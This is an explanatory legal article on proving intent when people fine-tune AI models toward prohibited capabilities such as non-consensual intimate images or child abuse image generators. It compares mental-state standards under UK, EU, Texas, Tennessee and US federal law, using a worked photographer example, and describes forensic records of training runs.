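# Proving intent when someone trains or fine-tunes an AI model toward a prohibited capability

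## What has to be proved, and about which act

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing artificial intelligence (AI) model on a smaller dataset to change what the model does. Companies, researchers and hobbyists routinely do it for ordinary reasons, but some people do it to get things the law forbids, such as sexual images of real people, child abuse images, malware or help with weapons. A prohibited capability is the ability to produce outputs that a law forbids making, supplying or using. Anyone with a copy of the model can test whether it has such a capability. It is harder to establish what the trainer had in mind, and many cases will depend on that. Lawyers call the state of mind a law requires for guilt or liability the mental element, or mens rea.

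*Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that criminal guilt generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind. Whoever builds or judges a case therefore has to identify the act first, and a fine-tuning project includes several acts that could qualify.

### What happens in a fine-tuning run

A fine-tuning run starts from a base model. To make one, developers train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, on an enormous general collection of text. *ALTO* (2026), a paper on managing many training jobs at once, describes this pre-training as the first of two broad phases, with fine-tuning as the second. Pre-training produces a set of weights, or parameters, the numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model.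 The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* explains that the public release of weights is central to debates on openness in AI because it lets other people adapt a model for their own ends.

Next the trainer needs a dataset of examples of the kind of output wanted. It can be small. *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025), a survey of fine-tuning methods, cites work in which researchers used less than 0.5% of the original dataset without losing performance on the task. The dataset's size helps show whether the trainer knew what was in it, because a person may well have read a few hundred examples but cannot have read several million.

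The training objective turns the dataset into a target. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the usual objective for text, which training tries to make as small as possible:

$$L = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_N}{N}, \qquad \ell_i = \sum_{t} \ln \frac{1}{p_{i,t}}$$

*N* is the number of examples, each *ℓ* is one example's total, and *p* with its two indices is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to the *t*-th word (strictly, word fragment) of the *i*-th example, given the words before it. If the model gives the right next word a probability of 1 in 100, that word adds about 4.6 to its example's total, compared with about 0.7 at 1 in 2. Lowering *L* therefore makes text like the dataset's more probable. In reinforcement learning, the trainer instead supplies a reward, which is a score for each output,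 and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. In both cases a person chose the target, but no term in the formula represents the purpose of the outputs, and this accounts for much of the difficulty of proving intent.

In the same experiments, the researchers froze the base model and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train only an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that changes a base model when loaded with it. LoRA leaves a large grid of numbers in the base model, *W*₀, unchanged and learns two thin grids, *B* and *A*. The model then runs with *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*, where *r* is the width of the thin grids and *α* is a scaling factor. For a grid 4,096 numbers on a side and an *r* of 16, the trainer learns about 131,000 new numbers and leaves the original 16.8 million unchanged. The adapter is a separate file holding only what the fine-tuning added, which is convenient for an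 investigator. *ALTO* calls LoRA the dominant method of its kind and lists Microsoft, Amazon and Google among the companies that sell it as a cloud service. Other trainers run it with free tools on their own machines, so the records of a run may be held by a large company or stored on one laptop.

The trainer also evaluates the model, usually on a set of examples called a validation dataset. *Mashup Learning* (2026) describes practitioners as aiming for the best quality they can get on this dataset. The trainer then saves the weights (each saved version is called a checkpoint) and may release the model to other people. Much of this can run unattended. *NNGPT* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to design other neural networks. The system logs error, accuracy and the code version in a local database as those networks train, fine-tunes its adapters after every 50 training runs,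 and publishes the results on Hugging Face, a host (a service that stores and distributes models uploaded by others).

### Whose state of mind

The state of mind that has to be proved is a human being's. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that present AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do. They conclude that the law should hold the people and organizations that design, train and use such systems to objective standards such as reasonable care. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, finds that most scholars similarly place criminal responsibility with the "human behind the machine". Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose letting courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the agent a legal person.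 Their proposal matters most when an agent does something nobody chose. Someone who gathers a dataset and starts a training run, however, has made choices that a court can examine in the ordinary way.

### The four mental states

The clearest vocabulary for describing intent comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published in 1962 for legislatures to adopt. It has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. The drafters wanted four defined terms to replace words like "maliciously" and "wickedly", which have no fixed meaning, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* notes. New Jersey's *2C:2-2. General requirements of culpability* (2022) follows the Code's definitions almost word for word, and Pennsylvania's *§ 302. General requirements of culpability* does much the same but uses "intentionally"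 instead of "purposely". Elsewhere, readers will still find the older terms "general intent" and "specific intent", which *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) describes as rightly criticized for being vague and confusing.

Suppose, for illustration, that a statute makes it an offense to create a model that generates sexual images of real people without their consent.

A man fine-tunes an image model on photographs of his former partner because he wants sexual images of her. He acts with purpose, meaning that the result is his conscious aim.

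A second man makes adapters to order. A customer sends him photographs of a named woman and explains what the adapter is for. The seller wants the fee and would have been just as happy with a different job, but he has no real doubt about what the file will produce. He therefore acts with knowledge, which means awareness that a fact exists or that a result is practically certain.

A third trainer is building a general image model from a large collection of pictures that someone else scraped from the web. She looks through a sample, sees what appear to be sexual pictures of identifiable people, and realizes that the model may reproduce them. She trains anyway because cleaning the collection would take a week. She is reckless because she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

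The fourth trainer uses the same collection without opening it and does not think of the risk, although the download page carried a warning. He is negligent if a reasonable person would have noticed the risk. Under the Code, his failure to notice it must also be a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

The last two trainers could produce models with identical weights. Testing the models would then not distinguish one trainer from the other, even though only one of them is guilty if the statute requires recklessness.

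Several of the Code's subsidiary rules affect how a party pleads such a case. Proof of a more culpable state satisfies a requirement for a lesser one, so evidence of purpose is enough where the statute requires only knowledge. If the statute specifies no mental state, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. Awareness of a high probability that a fact is true counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes the fact is false, and much of the law on willful blindness (believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it) comes from that rule. Purpose can also be conditional. A man who builds the model to use only if his former partner refuses to come back still has the purpose. Because recklessness requires an *unjustifiable* risk, which the Code ties to the "nature and purpose" of the person's conduct, the reason for training matters even where nobody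 has to prove purpose.

Strict liability requires proof of only the forbidden act or result, not of any of the four mental states. The Code largely limits it to minor violations and to other statutes whose drafters clearly intended it.

Civil-law systems, the codified systems of continental Europe and much of the rest of the world, also recognize conditional intent, or *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a result as possible and accepts it. This differs from the conditional purpose just described. German law counts it as full intention, alongside purpose and knowledge, as Duff explains in *Two Models of Criminal Fault* (2019), and classes other conscious risk-taking as negligence. The third trainer's recklessness would therefore count in Germany as intention if she accepted that real people's images might come out, and as negligence if she sincerely trusted that none would. Acceptance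 is hard to prove. In a 1988 case about a man who knew he had HIV and did not warn his sexual partners, a German court allowed the judges of fact to consider his character, his past life and the seriousness of the risk as evidence of his attitude. Duff records the worry that courts end up treating such evidence as the test itself.

### Capability and use

The invented statute above concerns only what the model can generate. Many real laws also require a further aim. Under those laws, a party has to distinguish intending the model to be able to produce certain outputs (intent as to capability) from intending those outputs to serve a harmful or unlawful end (intent as to use).

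Two people could download the same open-weight model and the same collection of abusive messages, and both fine-tune the model to write more messages like those. One moderates an online forum and wants thousands of new examples to train an abuse filter. The other wants to send the messages to a woman who testified against his brother. Their datasets, objectives, evaluation scores and saved weights could be identical. Neither can claim that the model learned to be abusive by accident, because both trained it to write abuse. An offense of making a model that generates abusive messages covers them both, unless the legislature included an exception for work like the moderator's. An offense of making one *with intent to harass* covers only the second person, and nobody could tell from the weights which of them made the model.

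Training nearly always shows intent as to *some* capability, though a trainer may aim at one ability and get another along with it. It often shows little about intended use. The distinction between capability and use has a firm legal basis. The *Model Penal Code* requires a mental state for "each material element" of an offense, and *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code*, a section of a criminal law treatise, calls this a straightforward elemental approach. The model's capability and the trainer's intended use can therefore be separate elements, each requiring a different mental state and different evidence.

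One of Coco's hypothetical cases has the same two layers. A software engineer at a state intelligence agency deliberately codes a social media algorithm to favor inflammatory posts about an ethnic minority, knowing that persecution will get worse as a result. The code would be strong evidence that the engineer meant to favor those posts. To prove that the engineer knew persecution would get worse, a prosecutor would want whatever the engineer had read, written or heard about the effects. Just Security makes a related point about general-purpose models, which have so many lawful uses that it is hard to show that a developer meant the unlawful ones. Fine-tuning makes it easier to show that a developer intended the capability, because someone who assembles a thousand examples of one kind of output has plainly chosen it, but it does little to show that the developer intended an unlawful use.

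### Which act, and when

A person who fine-tunes a model may collect data, train the model, possess the resulting weights, release them and use them. A legislature can forbid any one of these acts without forbidding the others. The relevant state of mind is the person's at the time of the act charged.

Suppose the forum moderator finishes her filter in March and keeps the adapter. In June she loses her job and uses the adapter to send abuse to her old manager. She has harassed him, but her training in March is still innocent. A mental state that exists before or after the act, but not during it, does not suffice. *§ 15.02 Temporal Concurrence*, another treatise section, gives the example of a woman who plans a killing, gives up the plan, befriends her intended victim and later kills him in a blameless hunting accident. She is not guilty of homicide. The moderator's June messages may still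 be *evidence* of what she was thinking in March, but a prosecutor who charges the training has to argue for that inference and can't simply point to the messages.

Possession is different because it continues over time. The *Model Penal Code* treats it as an act if the person knowingly obtained the thing, or was aware of controlling it for long enough to have got rid of it. An offense of possessing such a model with intent to harass could therefore begin in June, if the person forms that intent then, even though the file has not changed since March.

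A delay between the act and the harm does not matter, so long as the guilty state of mind coincides with the voluntary act that causes the harm. The same should hold for automated releases. If a trainer sets up a pipeline like the one in *NNGPT* to publish every new adapter, her act is most naturally the setting up, and the relevant knowledge is what she had then, even if she was asleep when the upload went out. *Connecting Mens Rea and Actus Reus* (Sugarman, 2026) questions this timing rule, arguing that overlap in time is not strictly necessary and that it is enough if the state of mind causes the act in the right way. A prosecutor would be rash to rely on that argument while the conventional account stands. It is safer to establish when the act took place and find evidence of the trainer's thinking from around that date.

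### How sure the court must be

In a US criminal trial, the prosecution must prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that the Constitution requires this, and a federal appeals court restated the rule in *United States v. Dority*. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt—Defined*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, describes the standard as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt and says that purely speculative doubt does not count. Judges in England and Wales tell jurors that they must be "sure". *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reports a survey that found a serious risk of jurors taking this to mean "absolutely certain", which is more than the law requires.

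Civil claims require much less proof. The claimant must show that the claim is "more probably true than not true", according to the Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof—Preponderance of the Evidence*. The Queensland Courts' *Reasonable Doubt* gives the same test under its Commonwealth name, the balance of probabilities. US law sets an intermediate standard for some matters, clear and convincing evidence, which the Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence* explains as a firm belief that the facts alleged are "highly probable".

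The man with the abusive messages might say that he too was building a filter. If the evidence makes harassment more likely but leaves the filter a real possibility, a civil claimant who has to prove his intent would win. A prosecutor who charged him with making the model with intent to harass would lose, even with overwhelming proof of what the model can do, because that intent is a separate element and a reasonable doubt about it is enough to acquit. If the prosecutor could have charged an offense without that element, the same evidence might have convicted the man.

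## Choosing the offense: what mental state each law requires

A photographer in England fine-tunes an adapter for an open-weight image model on 60 clothed portraits of an adult woman who once modeled for him and 300 nude studies of other adults. With the adapter loaded, the model produces convincing portraits of the woman and equally convincing nude pictures of her. In December 2026 he opens a website where customers pay to type a description and receive a picture. His messages to a friend show that he wanted to sell both portraits and nude pictures of the woman, though she had agreed only to the portraits.

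His state of mind is about as clear as a court could hope for. He may still be liable under one law and not another, because legislatures word the mental element differently and attach it to different acts. A prosecutor therefore has to read the statutes before deciding what evidence to look for. Only a few statutes cover making or adapting a model.

### Child abuse images in the UK

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds a section 46A to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 for England and Wales. The new section criminalizes making or adapting "a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for facilitating their creation, and sets a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". That covers an adapter, and arguably a dataset sorted and captioned to train one. The prosecution does not have to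 show that anyone generated an image.

AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were already illegal in the UK. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that models fine-tuned to produce them were not illegal, although offenders were training such models on abuse images or on a particular child's likeness and selling them to one another. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks this material, found a single webpage with links to models of 128 named victims.

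Parliament did not write "knowingly" or "intending" into the making offense, so any mental element has to come from the words "for use". Those words could refer to the maker's purpose, meaning that he adapted the model so that somebody could create these images with it. They could also describe the model itself, in which case a court would ask only whether it was suited to that use. Courts seem more likely to adopt the first reading. English courts presume that a serious crime has a mental element unless Parliament clearly excludes it, and the House of Lords applied that presumption to a sexual offense against a child in *B v DPP* (2000). Parliament also put an objective test in the intimate image offense in the same Act, so it could have written one here. A careful prosecutor would still prepare evidence of purpose, along with tests showing that the model works, because together they should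 satisfy either reading.

Purpose does not require desire here. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case, the House of Lords allowed a jury to find intention where the defendant foresaw a result as virtually certain. Someone who makes these adapters to order and cares only about the fee would struggle to deny making them for the use his customers had described.

A company that trains a general image model on scraped pictures, some of which turn out to be abuse images, may have been reckless, but it did not make the model *for* producing such images. This fits the government's assurance in the factsheet that the offense "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimize models specifically for abuse images. But a court will apply the words of the Act, so the assurance will hold only if the first court to interpret them reads them the same way.

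For possession or supply, the prosecution must prove that the thing is a generator, meaning someone made or adapted it for this use, and that the defendant possessed, supplied or offered to supply it. The defendant has a defense if he proves that he "did not know, and did not have cause to suspect" what it was. This is called a reverse burden because the defendant must prove the defense. In English law, he has to prove it only on the balance of probabilities.

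Honest ignorance is not enough, though. Suppose a man downloads a bundle of 200 adapters, one of which is a generator. He never opens that file, but its name and description make its function plain. He had cause to suspect, so the defense fails even if the jury believes every word he says. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms the standard is closer to negligence than to knowledge. (A separate defense protects someone who received the file without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time.)

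He might challenge the burden of proof. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees the presumption of innocence, and in *R v Lambert* (2001) most of the House of Lords judges thought that a similar rule in drugs law should require a defendant only to raise some evidence of ignorance, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. Courts have since decided such questions statute by statute. The gravity of child abuse offenses is a reason to leave the full burden on the defendant, as Parliament did, but the "cause to suspect" limb is a reason to reduce it, because that limb exposes people to prison for failing to suspect something.

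Charging a trainer with possession helps prosecutors little, although anyone who trains an adapter also possesses it. They still have to prove what the adapter was made for, and if the defendant made it, that probably means proving his purpose. The reverse burden helps them much more against people who get the adapter from someone else. If the maker's sales page shows what an adapter is for, a customer who downloaded it from that page has to explain why he didn't notice.

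Before charging any of this, a prosecutor has to check that the offense was in force on the day of the act. On August 25, 2026, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still listed section 72 as prospective, meaning not yet in force. Ministers have since made further commencement regulations, the orders that bring parts of an Act into force, which may set a date for section 72. The making offense doesn't cover training finished before that date, but keeping the file afterwards may be possession.

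The photographer is outside section 46A in any case, because he trained on adults and his adapter is for pictures of an adult.

### Intimate images in the UK

Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, inserts section 66I into the Sexual Offences Act. Section 66I makes it an offense to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images". The maximum sentence is three years. Unlike section 46A, section 66I does not criminalize possession.

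"For use" appears again, but this time Parliament defined it. A person makes a thing for that use if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would consider that he does. The prosecution must make the jury sure that a reasonable person would think so, but it doesn't have to prove what the trainer privately wanted. The circumstances presumably include the dataset, the adapter's name, the sample pictures and the advertising. The result is similar to negligence, although the reasonable person is judging what the thing was for rather than how carefully anyone behaved. A trainer who sincerely thought of his adapter as a figure-drawing aid can be guilty if no reasonable person would have seen it that way.

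Private messages are still useful evidence. A statement such as "this will do nudes of her" is one of the circumstances, and a jury that has read it will find the objective question easy. If the defendant deleted his messages and stays silent, that might leave a reasonable doubt under a purpose test, but under section 66I the dataset and the sales page may be enough.

The offense also does not require the forbidden use to be the only or main one. The photographer's portraits are a real and lawful use, but a reasonable person who saw 300 nude studies in the dataset and the nude pictures on sale would conclude that he also adapted the model to generate intimate images.

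The prosecution does not have to prove that the tool was for making pictures of people who had refused, but the defendant has a defense if he proves that he "took all reasonable steps" to prevent its use for intimate images of people without their consent. An artist who trains an adapter on her own body and keeps it on an encrypted drive should be able to prove this easily. The photographer can't, since he meant to sell pictures that the woman had not agreed to. The case is less clear for a trainer who uploads a file for anyone to download. A website can check customers' requests and refuse some of them, but a person who runs the file at home controls how it is used. A court will have to decide whether "all reasonable steps" covers only the steps available after release, which may be close to none, or also includes keeping the file private.

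The definition of a purported intimate image comes from section 66E, the offense of creating one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* brought that offense into force on February 6, 2026, for images of adults. The law in England now covers both the tool and the picture, so the photographer could face charges for each. In October, the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave police non-statutory guidance on the tool offenses, describing their target as "nudification tools". The guidance does not change the elements of those offenses.

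Sections 46A and 66I also apply to UK nationals and UK companies that act abroad. Each has further defenses for work on crime and for work done by the intelligence agencies or the communications regulator, Ofcom.

### The EU's two tests for providers

The European Union took a regulatory approach. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two practices to those prohibited by Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions have applied since December 2, 2026.

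Both points prohibit placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, but not training it. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the regulation) states that the rule should not stop providers "developing the technical capabilities" to generate such images. Someone who trains an adapter and leaves it on a drive has not broken this law, but may have broken a national criminal law.

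The new paragraph 1a sets out two alternative tests for providers, who develop and supply AI systems. One is whether generating the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". The AI Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so an authority can start with what the provider published. This evidence is less useful when the provider has disguised the system's purpose, for example by describing a nudification tool as a fashion app.

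The other test does not depend on candor. A provider breaches the prohibition if two things are true:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or interface make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

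This is a safeguards duty, which requires reasonable protections whatever the developer intended. A single freak output is not enough to breach it, because the outcome must be reproducible. The recital's examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. An authority can check all of this by testing the system and reading its documentation.

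Deployers, the people who use systems under their own authority, are liable only if they use a system "for the purpose of generating or manipulating such material". According to the recital, accidental generation does not count, and a person may keep using a poorly protected system to make lawful pictures. The EU thus holds those who can install safeguards to a stricter standard than deployers, who can't.

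The second provider test matters most for the photographer. His training data made nude pictures of the woman foreseeable and repeatable, and he had no safeguard against them, so it would not help him to argue that "the" intended purpose of his site was portraits and that the nude pictures were a sideline.

The AI Act is harder to apply to many people who fine-tune models. Supplying a product counts as placing it on the market only in the course of a commercial activity, even if the product is free. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. According to one of its recitals, a model is not an AI system until somebody adds further components, such as a user interface. If the photographer had posted only the adapter file, as a hobby, he could have argued on all three grounds that Article 5 did not apply to him.

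The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" also matters for the base model. If its developer released it with sound safeguards and the photographer trained them away, the developer can argue that producing the nude pictures required a significant modification. Neither the article nor the recital settles whether loading someone else's finished adapter, which takes a user a minute or two, counts as significant.

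The AI Act caps fines for breaching Article 5 at €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small businesses, the cap is the lower figure. Authorities setting the fine must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent, so a provider who fails the safeguards test may still want to prove that they meant no harm.

### "Intent" and "sole intent" in Texas

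The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), chapter 552 of the state's Business and Commerce Code, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Lawyers know it as TRAIGA, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. It does prohibit the development of certain systems, and almost every prohibition depends on intent, but the legislature did not use the same formula throughout:

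- A person may not develop or deploy a system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime.
- A person may not develop or deploy one "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. A disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, does not prove that intent by itself.
- A person may not develop or deploy one with the "sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights.
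- A person may not develop or distribute one with the "sole intent" of producing or distributing child pornography or unlawful deepfakes, or helping to produce them.
- A person may not "intentionally develop or distribute" one that holds sexual text conversations while imitating a child.

The last two come from the same section, 552.057, so it is hard to attribute the difference to careless drafting. A court will normally assume that "sole" adds to the meaning.

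The word "sole" can defeat a case. The photographer's messages prove that he intended to produce unlawful deepfakes, but they also prove that he intended to sell portraits. On the plain words, his intent was not "sole", and the better the evidence of his honest business, the weaker the state's claim. By contrast, a landlord who commissions a tenant-screening model both to save time and to keep out applicants of one religion is not helped by his legitimate aim, because the discrimination clause requires only "the intent".

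The Texas attorney general could reply that a lawful aim the developer thought of after the complaint arrived was not an aim he had while training. The section also refers to "an artificial intelligence system", which suggests looking at each system separately. If the photographer had trained one adapter for portraits and another for nude pictures, the second would have had a single purpose. Instead, he benefits from having put both in one file, which can hardly be what the legislature wanted. It probably wanted to protect developers of general-purpose models, and an ordinary intent requirement would have mostly achieved that. A defendant could even claim that his sole intent was to make money. A court should reject that claim, since money was his motive for producing the images and not an alternative to producing them, but the wording makes it arguable.

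Enforcement is milder than under the criminal laws. Only the attorney general can sue under the chapter, and he must first give written notice and allow 60 days to cure the violation. The civil penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, with up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. The chapter forbids developing these systems, but the attorney general cannot seek a penalty over one that nobody has deployed, so a developer who stops at training faces no penalty. A defendant is not liable merely because another person used the system in a prohibited way. The chapter also presumes that a person used reasonable care, although care is not part of the test in any of the clauses listed above.

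The chapter gives the attorney general a way to investigate intent. After receiving a complaint through his website, he can demand a description of the system's purpose, the type of data used to train it, the metrics its developer uses and its known limitations. The answers could show which outputs the developer was measuring and trying to improve.

### What "knowingly train" would have caught in Tennessee

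Tennessee has not made it a serious felony to train certain AI systems, although several bill trackers still report that it has. The legislature replaced the bill's original text before passing it. The version that Governor Bill Lee signed on May 22, 2026, requires a state advisory commission to study AI and report by January 31, 2027 (FastDemocracy, *SB 1493*, 2026).

Tennessee's *Senate Bill 1493*, as introduced in December 2025, clearly shows what happens when knowledge is the only mental element. The bill would have made it an offense to "knowingly train artificial intelligence to" do any of eight things. The list began with encouraging suicide and criminal homicide, but it also included providing emotional support, acting as a companion, giving information as if the AI were a licensed health professional, and simulating a human being in appearance, voice or mannerisms. Every item would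 have been a Class A felony, which in Tennessee carries 15 to 60 years in prison. Injured individuals could also have sued for $150,000 without proving their actual loss.

The bill defined "train" as using data to teach an AI system so that it could later make decisions from the information people give it. This definition covered both pre-training and fine-tuning. It also covered developing a large language model when the developer "knows that the model will be used to teach the A.I.", so it would have applied to some people who never worked on the final system.

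A charity that fine-tunes a model to comfort bereaved people between counseling sessions would have faced liability under the bill. Its staff choose gentle conversations as examples and test whether users feel supported, so they know what they are training the model to do, and the bill had no exception for training done well. A film studio that recreates an actor's voice with his permission would have faced the same problem, as would researchers who deliberately train a model to encourage self-harm to test whether a filter catches it.

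Tennessee's general criminal code treats a person as acting knowingly toward a result when he is aware that his conduct is reasonably certain to cause it. Anyone who trains a general chatbot on millions of human conversations can be reasonably certain that it will sometimes console people, and so may meet this standard without aiming for that result. A defense lawyer might argue, with some force, that "train to" implies an aim and therefore excludes a developer who merely foresaw emotional conversations. That argument would not help the charity, because consolation was its aim.

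A knowledge standard is sometimes narrow enough. A law against knowingly training a model to produce child abuse images would catch very few people with a good reason, and a legislature could list those reasons as exceptions. The Tennessee bill was too broad because it required only knowledge and covered outputs that are usually harmless. When a capability has both lawful and harmful uses, knowing about it is weak evidence of guilt, so a statute needs a further element such as intended harm or missing safeguards. The bill would have caught the photographer for simulating a woman's appearance, but it would have caught him equally if he had sold only the portraits she agreed to.

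### Weapons and malware

Few laws against weapons or malware mention AI models, so prosecutors usually charge the trainer with a crime he was working toward. Under the US biological weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 175, for example, a person faces up to life in prison if he knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system "for use as a weapon". The statute defines that phrase to cover any purpose other than protection, research or another peaceful use. Model weights are not an agent, toxin or delivery system, so training a model to help with a weapon is not the completed offense.

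Section 175 also punishes attempts. To prove an attempt, the government must show that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step toward it, beyond mere preparation. Federal courts took the substantial step test largely from the *Model Penal Code*, which requires the step to be "strongly corroborative" of the defendant's criminal purpose.

Whether fine-tuning could ever be a substantial step is untested. The Code's examples help the prosecution somewhat, since they include possessing materials "specially designed" for the crime, which might describe an adapter. But a man who has trained a model has only a source of advice, with no organism, no equipment and perhaps no settled plan, and vaccine researchers may want a model that answers many of the same questions. The training would count for much more alongside other acts. For example, if he also tried to buy a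 dangerous agent under a false name, each act would help show why he did the other.

The adapter's useless answers would not matter much, because the Code judges an attempt by the circumstances as the defendant believed them to be. Federal courts generally reach the same result for mistakes of fact, and a failed run can still be evidence of a serious plan.

Prosecutors who charge early must prove a more demanding mental state, which is that the defendant intended a weapon to be made. A trainer who builds the model to show off, or sells it to strangers without caring what they do with it, lacks that intent, and an attempt charge should fail.

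Prosecutors can instead charge conspiracy when two or more people are involved, and section 175 expressly covers it. Conspiracy requires an agreement to commit the crime and the intent that someone carry it out. The general federal conspiracy statute also requires an overt act, meaning an act that furthers the plan. Section 175 has no such requirement in its text, and in *Whitfield v. United States* (2005), a money laundering case, the Supreme Court declined to read the requirement into a conspiracy provision that omits it. If the same reasoning applies to section 175, the agreement itself completes the offense, and the training run is evidence of what the parties agreed to do. A hobbyist working alone cannot commit conspiracy, and under federal law an undercover agent who only pretends to agree does not count as the second person.

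Selling a model to someone with a criminal plan does not by itself make the seller a conspirator. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conspiracy conviction for supplying a doctor with morphine, but it relied on more than the company's knowledge. The company had encouraged very large orders of a restricted drug over several years, so jurors could infer that it had joined the doctor's scheme. A trainer who repeatedly adjusts an adapter to suit one customer's weapon project looks more like that company than an ordinary seller. Section 175 separately covers anyone who "knowingly assists" a foreign state or an organization in such a project, and a person who helps someone else commit a crime may be liable as an accomplice.

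For malware, the UK does have an offense that covers making the tool. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or adapt any article, including a program or data in electronic form, intending someone to use it for computer misuse such as hacking. The maximum sentence is two years. For supplying the article, it is enough to believe that someone is *likely* to use it that way. A security tester who trains a model to write attack code for authorized tests has not committed the making offense. If he then gives the model to a forum of criminals, he may be guilty under the lower standard for supply. US federal law has no general offense of making malware, so prosecutors would again turn to attempt or conspiracy, this time to damage computers.

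### The photographer's adapter under each law

The table assumes that each law applies to the photographer's conduct wherever it took place, and that the court accepts his messages as genuine. For section 46A, it uses the reading of "for use" that courts seem more likely to adopt.

| Law | Act covered | Mental state | Who bears the burden | Maximum penalty | The photographer's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
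| UK section 46A, making | Making or adapting a child abuse image generator | Purpose, from "for use" | Prosecution | 5 years | Not covered: the woman is an adult |
| UK section 46A, possession and supply | Possessing, supplying or offering one | Knowledge or cause to suspect | Prosecution on what the thing is; defendant on lack of knowledge and of cause to suspect | 5 years | Not covered, for the same reason |
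| UK section 66I | Making, adapting, supplying or offering an intimate image generator | What a reasonable person would consider it was for | Prosecution on the test; defendant on "all reasonable steps" | 3 years | Guilty: the nude use is plain, and he took no steps to prevent it |
| EU Article 5, provider | Placing a system on the market or putting it into service | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable and reproducible outcome without adequate safeguards | Enforcing authority | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In breach, at least under the safeguards test |
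| EU Article 5, deployer | Using a system | Purpose of generating the material | Enforcing authority | €35 million or 7% of turnover | In breach if he generates the nude pictures himself in the course of business |
| Texas section 552.057(1) | Developing or distributing a system for child pornography or unlawful deepfakes | "Sole intent" | Attorney general | $200,000 per violation, plus up to $40,000 a day if it continues | Probably not liable: he also wanted to sell lawful portraits |
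| Texas section 552.056 | Developing or deploying a system to discriminate unlawfully | "Intent" | Attorney general | As above | Not covered: he had no aim to discriminate |
| Tennessee SB 1493 as introduced (never law) | Training AI to do any of eight listed things | Knowledge | Prosecution | 60 years | Would have been guilty, even for the portraits alone |
| 18 U.S.C. 175, attempt or conspiracy | A substantial step toward a biological weapon, or an agreement to make one | Intent that the crime take place | Prosecution | Life | Not covered: he planned no weapon |
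| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Making, adapting or supplying a tool for computer misuse | Intent; for supply, belief in likely misuse is enough | Prosecution | 2 years | Not covered: the adapter only makes pictures |

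## Establishing what the model was trained to do and who trained it

A charge of making or adapting a model requires proof that the defendant made or adapted the model in question, and finding it on his laptop does not prove that. Suppose police in Manchester find an adapter that makes a popular open-weight image model produce nude pictures of one of the laptop owner's colleagues. He says he downloaded it from a forum. Section 66I does not cover possession, so if his story is true, he is not guilty of that offense. To convict him, the prosecution has to link the file to a training run and show that he was responsible for that run.

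### What a run leaves behind

If the training run took place on the laptop, an examiner may find most of the records below there. A cloud company or a hosting service may hold others and may delete them after a fixed time, so investigators should ask for them early.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset files | Which examples the trainer gathered, and how he sorted and captioned them | Whether any run used this version of the dataset |
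| Configuration file | The base model, the dataset's location, the number of passes over the data, the adapter's width *r* | Whether the run finished, and whether he chose the settings or copied them from a tutorial |
| Reward code | In reinforcement learning, exactly which outputs earned a high score | Whether the model learned to produce them |
| Evaluation results | Which abilities someone measured, and how the scores changed between versions | Whether he read them, since some tools run standard tests automatically |
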